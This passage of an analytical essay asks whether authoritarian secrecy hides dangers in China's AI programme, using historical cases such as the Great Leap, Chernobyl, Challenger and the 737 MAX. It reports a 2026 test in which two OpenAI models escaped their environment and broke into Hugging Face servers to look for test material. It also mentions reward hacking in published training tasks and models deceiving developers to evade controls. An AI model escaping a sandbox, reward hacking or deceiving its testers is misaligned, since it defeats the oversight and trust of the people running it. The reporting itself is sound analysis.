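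The unrest figures came from GDELT, a database compiled automatically from news reports. If the same police forces also became better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the measured decline in unrest would be a decline in reporting. Even so, the result is hard to dismiss, and research on other countries is broadly consistent with it. *Why does AI hinder democratization?* (Bownds, 2025) reproduces the abstract of a study by Chu and co-authors, which concludes that AI and communication technology have held back democracy in many countries over the past ten years. The study's explanation is that governments can combine the technology with administrative resources that civil society groups lack.

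Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can strengthen authoritarian rule in some settings. They distinguish between identifying a person whose photograph the police already have and searching a whole population for unknown opponents. Facial recognition is good at the first task. Police can use a camera at a square to see which known activists have arrived, and faces are much harder to falsify than opinions. This distinction largely reconciles the two bodies of research, since Beraja and colleagues studied crowd control, whereas Eddie Yang studied the detection of dissent in text.

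Facial recognition has its own limits as a means of control. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* points out that the protests of 2022 spread across China despite heavy surveillance and online censorship. In Iran, street cameras that detected women without headscarves failed to enforce the dress code or prevent the mass protests of January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived those protests through extreme violence that may have killed more than thirty thousand people. Journal of Democracy's *Jie (Jason) Lian* summarises a later article in which Lian argues that surveillance cameras still depend on people to make arrests, and those people can shirk or refuse.

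Suppressing protest can also leave the central government less informed. A crowd outside a county office alerts Beijing to a problem there, even if the county's reports are favorable. If cameras deter the crowd, Beijing has only the reports. In Kuran's example of preference falsification, fear of recognition would raise people's thresholds for joining a protest without changing their opinions. The government would appear safer but would have no warning if the thresholds suddenly fell.

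### Chatbots as advisers

An official who distrusts subordinates' reports could ask a language model instead. In a 2026 study in *PNAS Nexus*, Jennifer Pan and a colleague at Princeton asked four Chinese and five American models the same 145 politically sensitive questions. The Chinese models routinely gave no answer or a false one. They did so even when the questions were in English, which suggests that the shortage of uncensored Chinese training text was not the only cause.

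For an official, a confident false answer is worse than a refusal, which at least reveals that the subject is sensitive, so the official can look elsewhere. An official in a Chinese ministry who used one of these models to prepare a briefing might pass the party's own version of events to superiors as if it came from an independent source. However, the study tested models available to the public. The government could run an uncensored version for senior officials, just as it has long let them read secret news bulletins. Someone would still have to decide who may use it, and an official might hesitate to type a forbidden question into a system that records who asked.

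Using foreign models would only partly solve the problem. Yang (2024) notes in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that the government-backed encyclopaedia Baidu Baike has more than 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. When he asked ChatGPT why Mao was a great leader, it gave more praise in Chinese than in English. Waight, Yang and their co-authors (2026) found in *Nature* that adding state-coordinated media to a model's training data shifted its answers to political questions. UC San Diego, where one of the senior authors works, reports similar patterns across 37 countries. According to Fortune (2026), the Oversight Board that Meta set up to review its content decisions found that models from four large American companies refused requests to criticise governments more than twice as often when those governments restricted political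 speech.

Pan's comparison suggests that American models are still much better sources on Chinese politics than Chinese models. But an official who consults an American model in Chinese to check the party line may receive some of the party's own text, and could easily mistake it for foreign confirmation.

### Harvests and radiation

Harari's example of DNA differs from everything in Yang's experiment, because nobody can change their genes to please the government. Many facts that rulers in the earlier cases failed to learn also could not be changed to please them. Fear does not alter how a wheat field looks from a satellite or how much radiation a detector absorbs. AI can analyse satellite images faster and more cheaply than people can.

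Mao's government could have learned a good deal from satellite images. They would have shown the area under grain shrinking by 13% between 1957 and 1959, although Beijing had encouraged part of this reduction itself. The yield of each field is harder to measure. Analysts have to train the software to match shades of green to tonnes of grain, using fields whose harvest somebody has weighed. If the weights come from county offices that have doubled them, the software will estimate 8 tonnes for a field that produced 4.

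In 1958 some provinces exaggerated their harvests far more than others, so software that learned from each province's own figures could have ranked a hungry province among the richest. Uniform exaggeration would have left the ranking correct. If trustworthy outsiders harvested and weighed a small number of plots, their measurements would largely solve the problem. They would serve the same purpose as the Twitter posts did for censorship, with the advantage that wheat doesn't change in response to being measured, as people's speech can.

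Sensors are most useful when their readings go directly to several organisations, any of which can raise the alarm. Officials at Chernobyl could dismiss the readings of one man with a better radiation meter, but they had no control over the detectors in Sweden. With a denser automatic network, Moscow might have learned within an hour what a government commission took most of a day to accept. The network would not have prevented the explosion, because physicists had already measured the fault that the operators were not warned about.

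AI could also compare records that different offices keep, but better detection does not help much when the people it exposes can cancel the inquiry or edit the data. In Riazan, software would quickly have detected the sudden jump in meat deliveries, but a senior statistical official noticed it too, and Larionov had the investigators recalled. In Wuhan, provincial authorities reportedly deleted two cases that had already reached the national network.

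A ruler can also reject a sensor's reading. A satellite estimate of the 1959 harvest would have contradicted Mao's belief that peasants were hiding large amounts of grain, but somebody would have had to bring it to him a few months after he dismissed Peng Dehuai for criticizing the Great Leap Forward.

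## China's AI programme and the reporting of AI dangers

China is much closer to building advanced AI than any other authoritarian state. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, ranked fourth among 189 models compared by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Zhou Li's Chinese essay on the state of AI, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (2026). American companies have since released stronger models.

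*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* classes Mao's regime as fanatical, but not the present Chinese government. China today is therefore evidence of whether engineers and officials in a cautious one-party state pass on bad news about AI, but not of what fanatics would do with the same technology. China has had no known AI catastrophe, but outsiders could not easily tell whether that is because its industry is safe or because censors have hidden the failures.

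### Haste, censorship and bad crisis management

Drexel and Kelley (2023), two researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the best-known case for worrying about China in particular. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, they argued that the danger of AI accidents is "most severe in China", for three connected reasons.

China's government wants the country to be the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030, and Drexel and Kelley think a challenger in a technology race usually accepts more risk than the leader. The government also censors news of accidents, which produces what they call "disaster amnesia". People who never hear about past disasters cannot demand better rules, so careless companies face few consequences and the public stays optimistic about new technology. Officials also risk their careers by reporting bad news, so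 a small accident can grow into a large one before their superiors hear of it.

A year later, CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Drexel and Caleb Withers, gave the same three reasons and called the "outsized likelihood" of an AI catastrophe starting in China perhaps the most underappreciated part of the problem. Drexel and Withers define a catastrophe as an event that needs the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it. Their examples include biological weapons developed with AI, a financial collapse caused by AI trading and an accidental exchange of fire between automated weapons. Loss of control is only one of the many technical problems they list, so most of their argument concerns accidents and misuse. However, an official who hides a failed safety test has the same motives as one who hides a chemical leak.

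### Comparing accident records

Drexel and Kelley argue that an AI accident is more likely to begin in China and that the government would handle it badly. Their evidence for the second claim is stronger. In the 1990s at least a million Chinese people contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Local officials suppressed the evidence for years, and many of them were later promoted. The concealment of SARS and the delay in Wuhan at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic followed a similar pattern.

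The first claim needs evidence about how often accidents happen, but Drexel and Kelley mostly list examples, including a rocket that hit a Chinese town in 1996, toxic toothpaste in 2007, poisoned infant formula in 2008 and a collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou in 2011, after which the authorities buried the wreckage. One could compile a long list for any large industrial country. Drexel and Kelley give no accident rates for China or the United States, and some Chinese industries have become much safer. Officially reported deaths in coal mines fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to a few hundred a year by the late 2010s. Officials may have hidden some deaths, but probably not enough to explain so large a fall.

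He Jiankui edited the genes of human embryos and in 2018 announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. His case is ambiguous. Drexel and Kelley stress the praise he first received in China and his return to research after prison. But he had hidden the experiment himself, and the state did imprison him.

They are also more generous to the United States. To show that American disasters lead to reform, they cite rail safety rules that Ohio's legislators were still working on after a derailment in February 2023, but they dismiss the reforms China announced after its own disasters as having had little effect. Their three warnings about software and AI all come from outside China: the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly wiped out a trillion dollars in share value; drug researchers who used AI to design 40,000 potential weapons in under six hours; and NotPetya, a Russian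 cyberattack on Ukraine that spread around the world. They do acknowledge that the United States faces a high risk of costly failures because it leads the field.

Drexel and Kelley's evidence about attitudes to AI has a similar gap. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. This survey covered the general public rather than the engineers who develop AI. Drexel and Kelley cite surveys in which American AI engineers appear at least as worried about safety as the general public, but no comparable surveys of Chinese engineers.

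### Scientists with access to the leadership

When Drexel and Kelley wrote their article, few people in China were publicly discussing extreme risks from AI. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for international safety standards was "all for show". Chinese scientists who worry about extreme risks have since gained a more official platform.

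In February 2025 a group of Chinese AI experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science; and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) studied its work through dozens of interviews in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They believe that several of these experts are sincerely concerned about catastrophic risks, and suggest that the experts may have influenced a speech by Xi Jinping.

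These people can probably get a warning to the leadership, but they may not have much to report. The association is a network of existing institutions, and its main task is to represent China abroad. As of mid-2025, it did not appear equipped to test Chinese models itself. Three of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test for political content that the government dislikes and for dangers such as advice on making toxic chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work sometimes unclear, and they suspect that the government supports the association mainly to have a voice in international discussions.

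Experts have changed Chinese AI policy at least once. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and output. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how scholars held roundtables and published articles proposing specific changes, while the technology company Baidu quietly lobbied for similar ones. The final rules, issued in July, adopted many of these suggestions.

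This shows that Chinese regulators will listen when specialists say that a rule cannot work. But the leadership was especially receptive then because ChatGPT had just shown how far Chinese companies had fallen behind, the economy was weak, and the specialists were asking for looser rules. A scientist who wanted to delay a leading Chinese model would be asking for the opposite. Singer and Sheehan find that Beijing favours growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens control when it feels strong. Neither phase is ideal for reporting technical dangers. Delays are unwelcome when Beijing favours growth, and when it tightened control from 2020 to 2022, its regulations dealt mainly with what citizens could read and see.

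### Alarm in the party press

Chinese publications discuss the dangers of AI quite openly. In January 2026 the *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, published Peng Fei and Zeng Yi's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators and a prominent AI safety scientist. That September the *Global Times* reported that three researchers at the American company Anthropic feared AI could destroy humanity within the decade; Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) translates the article. The business website Huxiu also published *迎接被深度“去权”的未来* (2026), an article on humans losing control of their own fate.

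The most authoritative warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing added that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing wants laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. The journal's readers include senior officials, so it would be hard to argue that the party has forbidden the subject.

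Two weeks earlier, on 3 November, China's economic planning agency had said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. This is more concrete than an essay, but it is still a promise until the standards exist.

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post cautions that the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. Chinese companies have not slowed down, and Zhipu, a leading developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

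The party has also made clear which conclusions it does not want. When Anthropic's chief executive proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called the idea "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). The same month, Xi said in Washington that AI must remain under human control. An official could reasonably conclude from these statements that it is safe to call AI dangerous but risky to suggest that China build it more slowly.

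The leadership may yet accept less convenient conclusions. In *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026), the China analyst Kyle Chan points out that Chinese policymakers were not always convinced that climate change was serious. In his account, they reached a turning point in the late 2000s and now genuinely want to cut emissions, even though the country has plenty of coal. He argues that AI safety will likewise need to become a domestic priority instead of a foreign demand. The comparison is encouraging, but scientists all over the world measure the climate, and the Chinese government could act without any official admitting to a particular failure. Only a few employees might know about a dangerous flaw in an unreleased Chinese model, and reporting it would embarrass their company and perhaps the officials who had promoted it.

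### Whose failures become public

In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could find and exploit software flaws. It had relaxed their safety limits for the test but had not allowed them direct access to the internet. The models exploited a flaw to get out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and found a way into its servers to look for it. Shortly after the break-in, *Qiushi*'s website published Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), whose title asks who should take the blame if AI runs out of control.

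Zhong takes the danger seriously and explains it well, but also presents the incident as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. The commentary relies on details that OpenAI disclosed. Neither Zhong nor Qing mentions a failure of a Chinese model. Qing does describe AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems in several cities during 2026, and flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries, but does not name the models or their makers.

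Approved warnings of this kind can still be useful, since a leader who reads about the OpenAI incident may ask whether the same could happen in China. But the leader needs reports from Chinese laboratories to get an honest answer. In 1986, Chernobyl's operators would have learned nothing about their own control rods from *Pravda* articles on the dangers of American reactors.

Chinese developers publish some evidence of flaws in their own models. In September 2025 DeepSeek included safety tests in a paper in *Nature* about its R1 model, and reported that users could fairly easily get round the model's built-in restrictions. More important, many Chinese companies release the weights of their best models, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Anyone with enough computing power can download and test these models, and the Chinese government cannot stop foreign laboratories from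 publishing what they find. The Soviet Union never gave its rivals comparable access to its reactors.

Outsiders can test only what a company releases, though, so they cannot see what went wrong during training or in an unreleased model. Problems in training may be common. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) examined tasks used to train models by trial and error. Models often find ways to score well on such tasks without solving them. Two-thirds of the training tasks that the Chinese company Xiaomi published for its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through the code's change history, where a model may be able to find the answer. Outsiders could find this flaw only because Xiaomi had published the tasks.

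CMLKevin and Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, estimate that the main Chinese AI companies each have only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They say that project leaders prefer to assign senior researchers to making models more capable, and that companies see slowing development as too costly. They are seeking funds to do auditing themselves, so they have some reason to stress the shortage. If their estimate is roughly right, a manager could suppress a warning by silencing very few people, and many problems might go unnoticed, which better reporting could not fix.

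### Duties to report

China already requires companies to report many kinds of technical trouble, often on shorter deadlines than Western governments set. The table compares its main rules with those that the European Union and California have adopted for the most capable AI models.

| | What companies must report | To whom and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents | Cyberspace authorities, usually within four hours; for critical infrastructure, sector regulators and police within one hour |
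| China | Security flaws in a company's own software products | Industry ministry, within two days |
| China | Illegal content that a chatbot generates | The relevant regulator |
| European Union | Serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay |
| California (2025 law) | Critical safety incidents, including some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls | State emergency office, within 15 days |

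A Chinese company whose model broke into another company's servers would probably have to report a cybersecurity incident if the damage was serious enough. If a model merely misled its testers, the incident would fit none of the Chinese categories in the table. It might not count as a serious incident in Europe either, because the definition there depends on actual harm. California's law comes closest to covering this kind of warning sign, but it applies only when the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and the developer was not running a test designed to provoke it. The standards that Beijing promised in November could fill the gap in China's rules if they cover failures inside the laboratory.

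Chinese reports also go to the state, which decides who else hears about them. Rules from 2021 forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished software flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Governments have good reason to keep such flaws secret until they are fixed, because attackers could use the details. But Qing complains that incompatible national rules on reporting and disclosing flaws delayed the response to the open-source failures of 2026, and China's restriction is one of those rules. Beijing could therefore know about a danger in a model while everyone else who uses it goes unwarned. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, though it must publish anonymised summaries.

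### What an engineer can say

Before a company can report a failure, someone has to tell its managers, and may have to go over their heads. In Webster's interview, Kelley said that Chinese whistle-blowers have "essentially no protections" and seldom succeed in alerting the public, which must discourage others from trying. This overstates the gap in written law, since China's Work Safety Law prohibits employers from dismissing workers or cutting their pay for reporting safety violations, and offers rewards for reporting serious hazards. However, the law was drafted with mines and factories in mind, and it would do little to help a worker whom the police accuse of spreading rumours. California's law specifically protects employees responsible for assessing critical AI risks, and the EU extends its general whistle-blower protections to people who report breaches of its AI Act. Neither can guarantee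 that reporting won't end an engineer's career, but journalists and independent courts make retaliation harder to hide.

Some Chinese engineers speak publicly about the dangers of AI. On 13 September 2026 Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote a blog post that spread widely online. In the passages translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), Liu predicted that AI would soon match his own specialised programming skills, and described a "cruel arms race" in which slowing down would achieve nothing because other companies would carry on. He seems to have felt free to criticise the race and his own part in it. But after suggesting that AI might lead to communism, he broke off because he feared that censors would block the post. He was most suspicious of Anthropic and OpenAI, and no Chinese official would object to that. It is unclear from the post what would have happened if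 he had described a dangerous fault in a DeepSeek model.

Fear of punishment after an accident could silence people even where the law allows them to speak. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says that if an AI no longer obeyed, Beijing might cut the power, black out the internet and "haul in those responsible". The first two measures might work if the authorities learned of the problem early enough. But an engineer who expects to be hauled in has a strong reason to try to fix the problem quietly first, and by the time the authorities find out, cutting the power may no longer help. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents partly address this by allowing lighter treatment for companies that took sensible precautions and reported promptly.

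In September 2026 China and the United States also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Lee. It could let each government hear about the other's accidents directly, instead of from the news as Moscow's neighbours did in 1986. But Chinese officials can pass on only what Chinese companies have told them, and telling Washington about a domestic failure would be even more embarrassing than telling Beijing.

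## What the cases share, and how disasters in open societies compare

China's AI programme has had no known catastrophe, so the historical cases remain the best evidence of what happens when a dogmatic regime misses or ignores bad news. The table's last column counts from when someone inside the system first had the essential facts.

| Case | Who knew | How the information failed | What the leadership did | What forced a correction | How long it took |
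|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Leap Forward | Villagers and local officials; Beijing in part by early 1959 | False and suppressed reports, then a rejected warning | Kept collecting and exporting grain | Mass death and the Xinyang report | About two years |
| Soviet plan fraud (Riazan) | District and provincial officials, some inspectors | False and suppressed reports | Praised the record and called off inspectors | Farms ran out of cattle and money | About a year and a half |
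| Chernobyl | Reactor designers and some physicists | Withheld warning | Let a proposed safety limit lapse | The explosion | Over two years |
| Wuhan | Doctors, laboratories and local officials; Beijing in part by 14 January | Suppressed reports, then a withheld warning | Prepared in secret | Cases outside Wuhan and the third expert team | About three weeks |

### When a better report would have helped

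Some accurate reports reached the top and achieved little. Stalin read the true census total in 1937, suppressed it and had the statisticians arrested. Mao knew by April 1959 that the harvest figures were false, but three months later he dismissed Peng Dehuai partly for saying so. The Chinese leadership was willing to act on reports from Wuhan, and locked down the city of more than ten million people within three days of confirming human transmission, so earlier reports would probably have made a real difference. At Chernobyl, the operators were the ones who needed a warning and had every reason to heed it, so it hardly mattered how the Politburo would have responded.

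The value of better reporting therefore depends on both the chance that a true report arrives and the chance that the person who receives it acts. Suppose a new inspectorate raises the chance that a true report arrives from 20% to 80%. The chance of a response then rises from 18% to 72% if the leader acts on 90% of the reports received, but only from 2% to 8% if the leader acts on 10%. These numbers are invented, and the second case overstates the inspectorate's benefit, because inspectors who have seen a leader punish one messenger will be slower to send the next report.

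The role of doctrine also varied. It was central to the famine, because Mao's critics had to challenge a campaign that he had made a test of loyalty. It mattered much less at Riazan, Chernobyl and Wuhan. Secrecy, production targets and fear of superiors explain much of what happened in these cases, and all of them exist in democracies too.

### The *Challenger* launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, but cold rubber is slow to fill a gap. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, compared sealing a joint with cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

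NASA knew the joints were a weak point. In December 1982 it had classified the seal as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after gas had got past a failed first ring and damaged the second, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. Senior shuttle managers knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers, according to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

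The forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F (−3°C). The evening before, Thiokol's engineers in Utah recommended in a telephone conference with NASA that the launch wait until the joints reached at least 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. On that flight, gas had blown past the first ring and blackened the grease. NASA officials asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said that he was "appalled" by the recommendation but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

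Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision without the engineers, and Thiokol recommended a launch. Lund later testified that the company had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it was trying to prove that it wasn't. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that Thiokol could not have proved this, because most of the seals did not fail the next morning.

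The objections went no higher than Marshall. Around midnight Mulloy and his superior, Stanley Reinartz, telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, to discuss ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but they apparently did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, the launch director and two other senior officials testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, and that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves instead of passing them on.

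A mistake in handling the data had also weakened the engineers' case. The people on the call compared the temperatures of flights on which gas had damaged the rings, and the damage at 75°F seemed to rule out a simple effect of cold. They left out the flights without damage, all of which had been warm. NASA had recovered the boosters from 23 earlier flights. On all four flights with joints below 65°F the rings had suffered damage, compared with only 3 of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was

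7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 = 1/253.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, which Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* discusses, offers a different explanation from the commission's. She called it "normalization of deviance". The original design allowed no damage to the rings. When gas first damaged one and the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers studied the damage, calculated a safety margin and judged the damage acceptable. They did the same after later flights, until damage that should have alarmed them had become routine. Aldrich's testimony supports this account. NASA had stopped classifying ring damage as an anomaly, so it no longer triggered the reports that would have reached him.

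*Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the commission's harsher view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The disagreement affects the choice of remedy. If managers knowingly hid a danger, protection for whistle-blowers and a direct line to senior officials might have saved the crew. If Vaughan is right, most of them sincerely believed the risk was acceptable and would have told their superiors so. Both accounts are probably partly true, since Reinartz admitted that he had personally decided not to take the matter higher.

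Boisjoly felt that he had been able to have his say, and the police did not summon him for it. But open argument did not protect everyone. Thiokol demoted Allan McDonald, its representative at the launch site, after he told the commission that he had opposed the launch. The company restored his position when members of Congress threatened its contracts.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. Its larger engines changed how the plane handled in some situations, so Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so if that sensor failed, the software could repeatedly push the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

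Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS because it wanted airlines to be able to move crews from the older 737 without expensive simulator training. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars per plane if regulators required this training. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training did not know that Boeing had made the system much more powerful. In a simulator in 2012, one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the outcome catastrophic, but the company still assumed that airline crews would respond within about four seconds.

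On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Boeing's first bulletin to airlines described the symptoms without naming the software, MCAS, and most pilots didn't learn it existed until the second week of November. In December the FAA estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people.

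China's aviation regulator grounded the plane the next day, and the FAA followed on 13 March, after most of the world. An authoritarian state acted on the danger before the country that built the aircraft and held most of the information about it. China had less to lose commercially, but its regulator could make the decision without secret information, by treating two similar crashes in five months as a warning.

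The resulting congressional inquiry lasted 18 months. Investigators held five hearings, received about 600,000 pages of records and heard from many whistle-blowers, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the committee's five themes, along with production pressure and Boeing's influence over its regulator. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reported that the committee also found FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

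Democratic staff wrote the House Transportation Committee's findings on Boeing and the FAA, and the committee's Republicans did not endorse them, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee treated this as evidence against the rules, since an aircraft model that complied with them had crashed twice. In 2021 Boeing admitted to prosecutors that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

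### Exposure and repair

The 737 MAX resembles Chernobyl quite closely. In both cases the designers knew about a feature that could make the machine work against its operators, but the operators did not, and the designers assumed that normal procedure would control the danger. *Challenger* is closer to Wuhan, because specialists recognised the danger in time and their immediate superiors stopped the warning. Democracy did not prevent the failures at Thiokol and Boeing, where nobody had to fear prison but the risk of losing a contract or a promotion was enough to distort information.

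The main difference was how quickly the facts became public afterwards. The Rogers Commission opened its hearings nine days after the *Challenger* accident. By the end of February Thiokol's engineers had described the telephone conference under oath, and in June the government published the full report. Soviet experts did not acknowledge the effect of Chernobyl's control rods until 1987, and two decades passed before outsiders could estimate how many people had died in the Great Leap famine. China's leaders responded to the new coronavirus much faster, but Xi's instructions of 7 January 2020 are still secret.

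Publicity limits the damage only if it comes before the next failure, and even then it may not be enough. Boeing had to disclose MCAS within two weeks of the first 737 MAX crash, but a second crash still followed. A thorough inquiry does not guarantee lasting reform either. NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* in 2003 after years of treating strikes by falling insulating foam as routine, which closely repeated what Vaughan had described in the *Challenger* case. The Soviet government, despite its secrecy, made its remaining RBMK reactors safer within months of the Chernobyl accident.

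### A list of disasters proves little

These cases don't show whether dictatorships have more disasters than democracies, because they include only disasters. Using them to answer that question would repeat the mistake of the people who compared only the damaged O-rings and left out the undamaged ones.

Suppose that dictatorships and democracies each run 1,000 large projects, and ten of each end in disaster, a rate of 1% under both systems. Officials hide bad news in all of the dictatorial projects and in 500 of the democratic ones. A historian who investigates only the ten disasters in dictatorships will find hidden reports every time and may conclude that dictatorship caused the disasters. To discover that the rates are equal, the historian would have to examine the other 990 dictatorial projects, in which officials also hid bad news but no disaster followed.

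Secrecy biases the comparison the other way. If the dictatorships in this example conceal four of their ten disasters, they will seem safer than the democracies, with six known disasters against ten. The Soviet government, for example, did not acknowledge until 1989 that a tank of nuclear waste had exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals in 1957. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam in Henan and others nearby collapsed during a typhoon, killing at least 26,000 people and perhaps several times as many. China kept the toll secret for years.

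A single hidden disaster on this scale can distort a global comparison. *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost*, a study of energy accidents since 1800, counts more than 278,000 deaths and attributes 67% to hydroelectric dams. The Banqiao dam failure probably accounts for most of those. Before China disclosed the toll, researchers would have reached a very different conclusion about which kinds of energy are dangerous.

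### Light seen from space

Economic statistics offer a better test of false reporting, because researchers can compare many countries against a measurement that governments find hard to fake. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martinez used satellite images of light at night, since richer places generally emit more light from homes, streets and factories. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's research summary of the same title, he combined data from 184 countries between 1992 and 2013 with Freedom House's ratings of political freedom.

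Martinez examined how much reported GDP rose for a given increase in light, and whether this depended on the kind of government, rather than trying to calculate each country's true output from its lights. Suppose a 10% increase in light typically accompanies 3% growth in reported GDP in free countries and 4% in unfree ones. Either the unfree economies really grow more for a given increase in light, or their governments exaggerate. Martinez found a gap of this kind and estimated that autocracies overstate annual growth by about 35%, so they would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. At those rates, an economy that had grown by 49% over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70%.

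Autocracies may differ in other ways that affect light. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (Martinez, 2017), an earlier draft, tests for differences in economic structure, statistical capacity, urbanisation and access to electricity, and finds that none of them explains the gap. It also shows that the gap widens when governments have more reason to lie: when growth is low, before elections, and after a country has become too rich for certain kinds of foreign aid. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018), the gap was smaller where institutions were more independent and larger in autocracies that had once been communist. This pattern is harder to explain by differences in lighting than the average gap is.

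The 35% estimate still has limits. Night lights are a crude measure of an economy that is shifting from factories to services, and the early satellites could not distinguish bright city centres from even brighter ones. The estimate is also an average, so it does not show how much any particular country exaggerates. Democracies are not an entirely honest baseline either. Ho Fai Chan and co-authors also used night lights and found that democratic governments gained popular support after overstating growth. Each 1% of overstatement was associated with a 0.5% increase in intentions to vote for the incumbent. If most democracies exaggerate somewhat, Martinez has measured only the additional exaggeration in autocracies.

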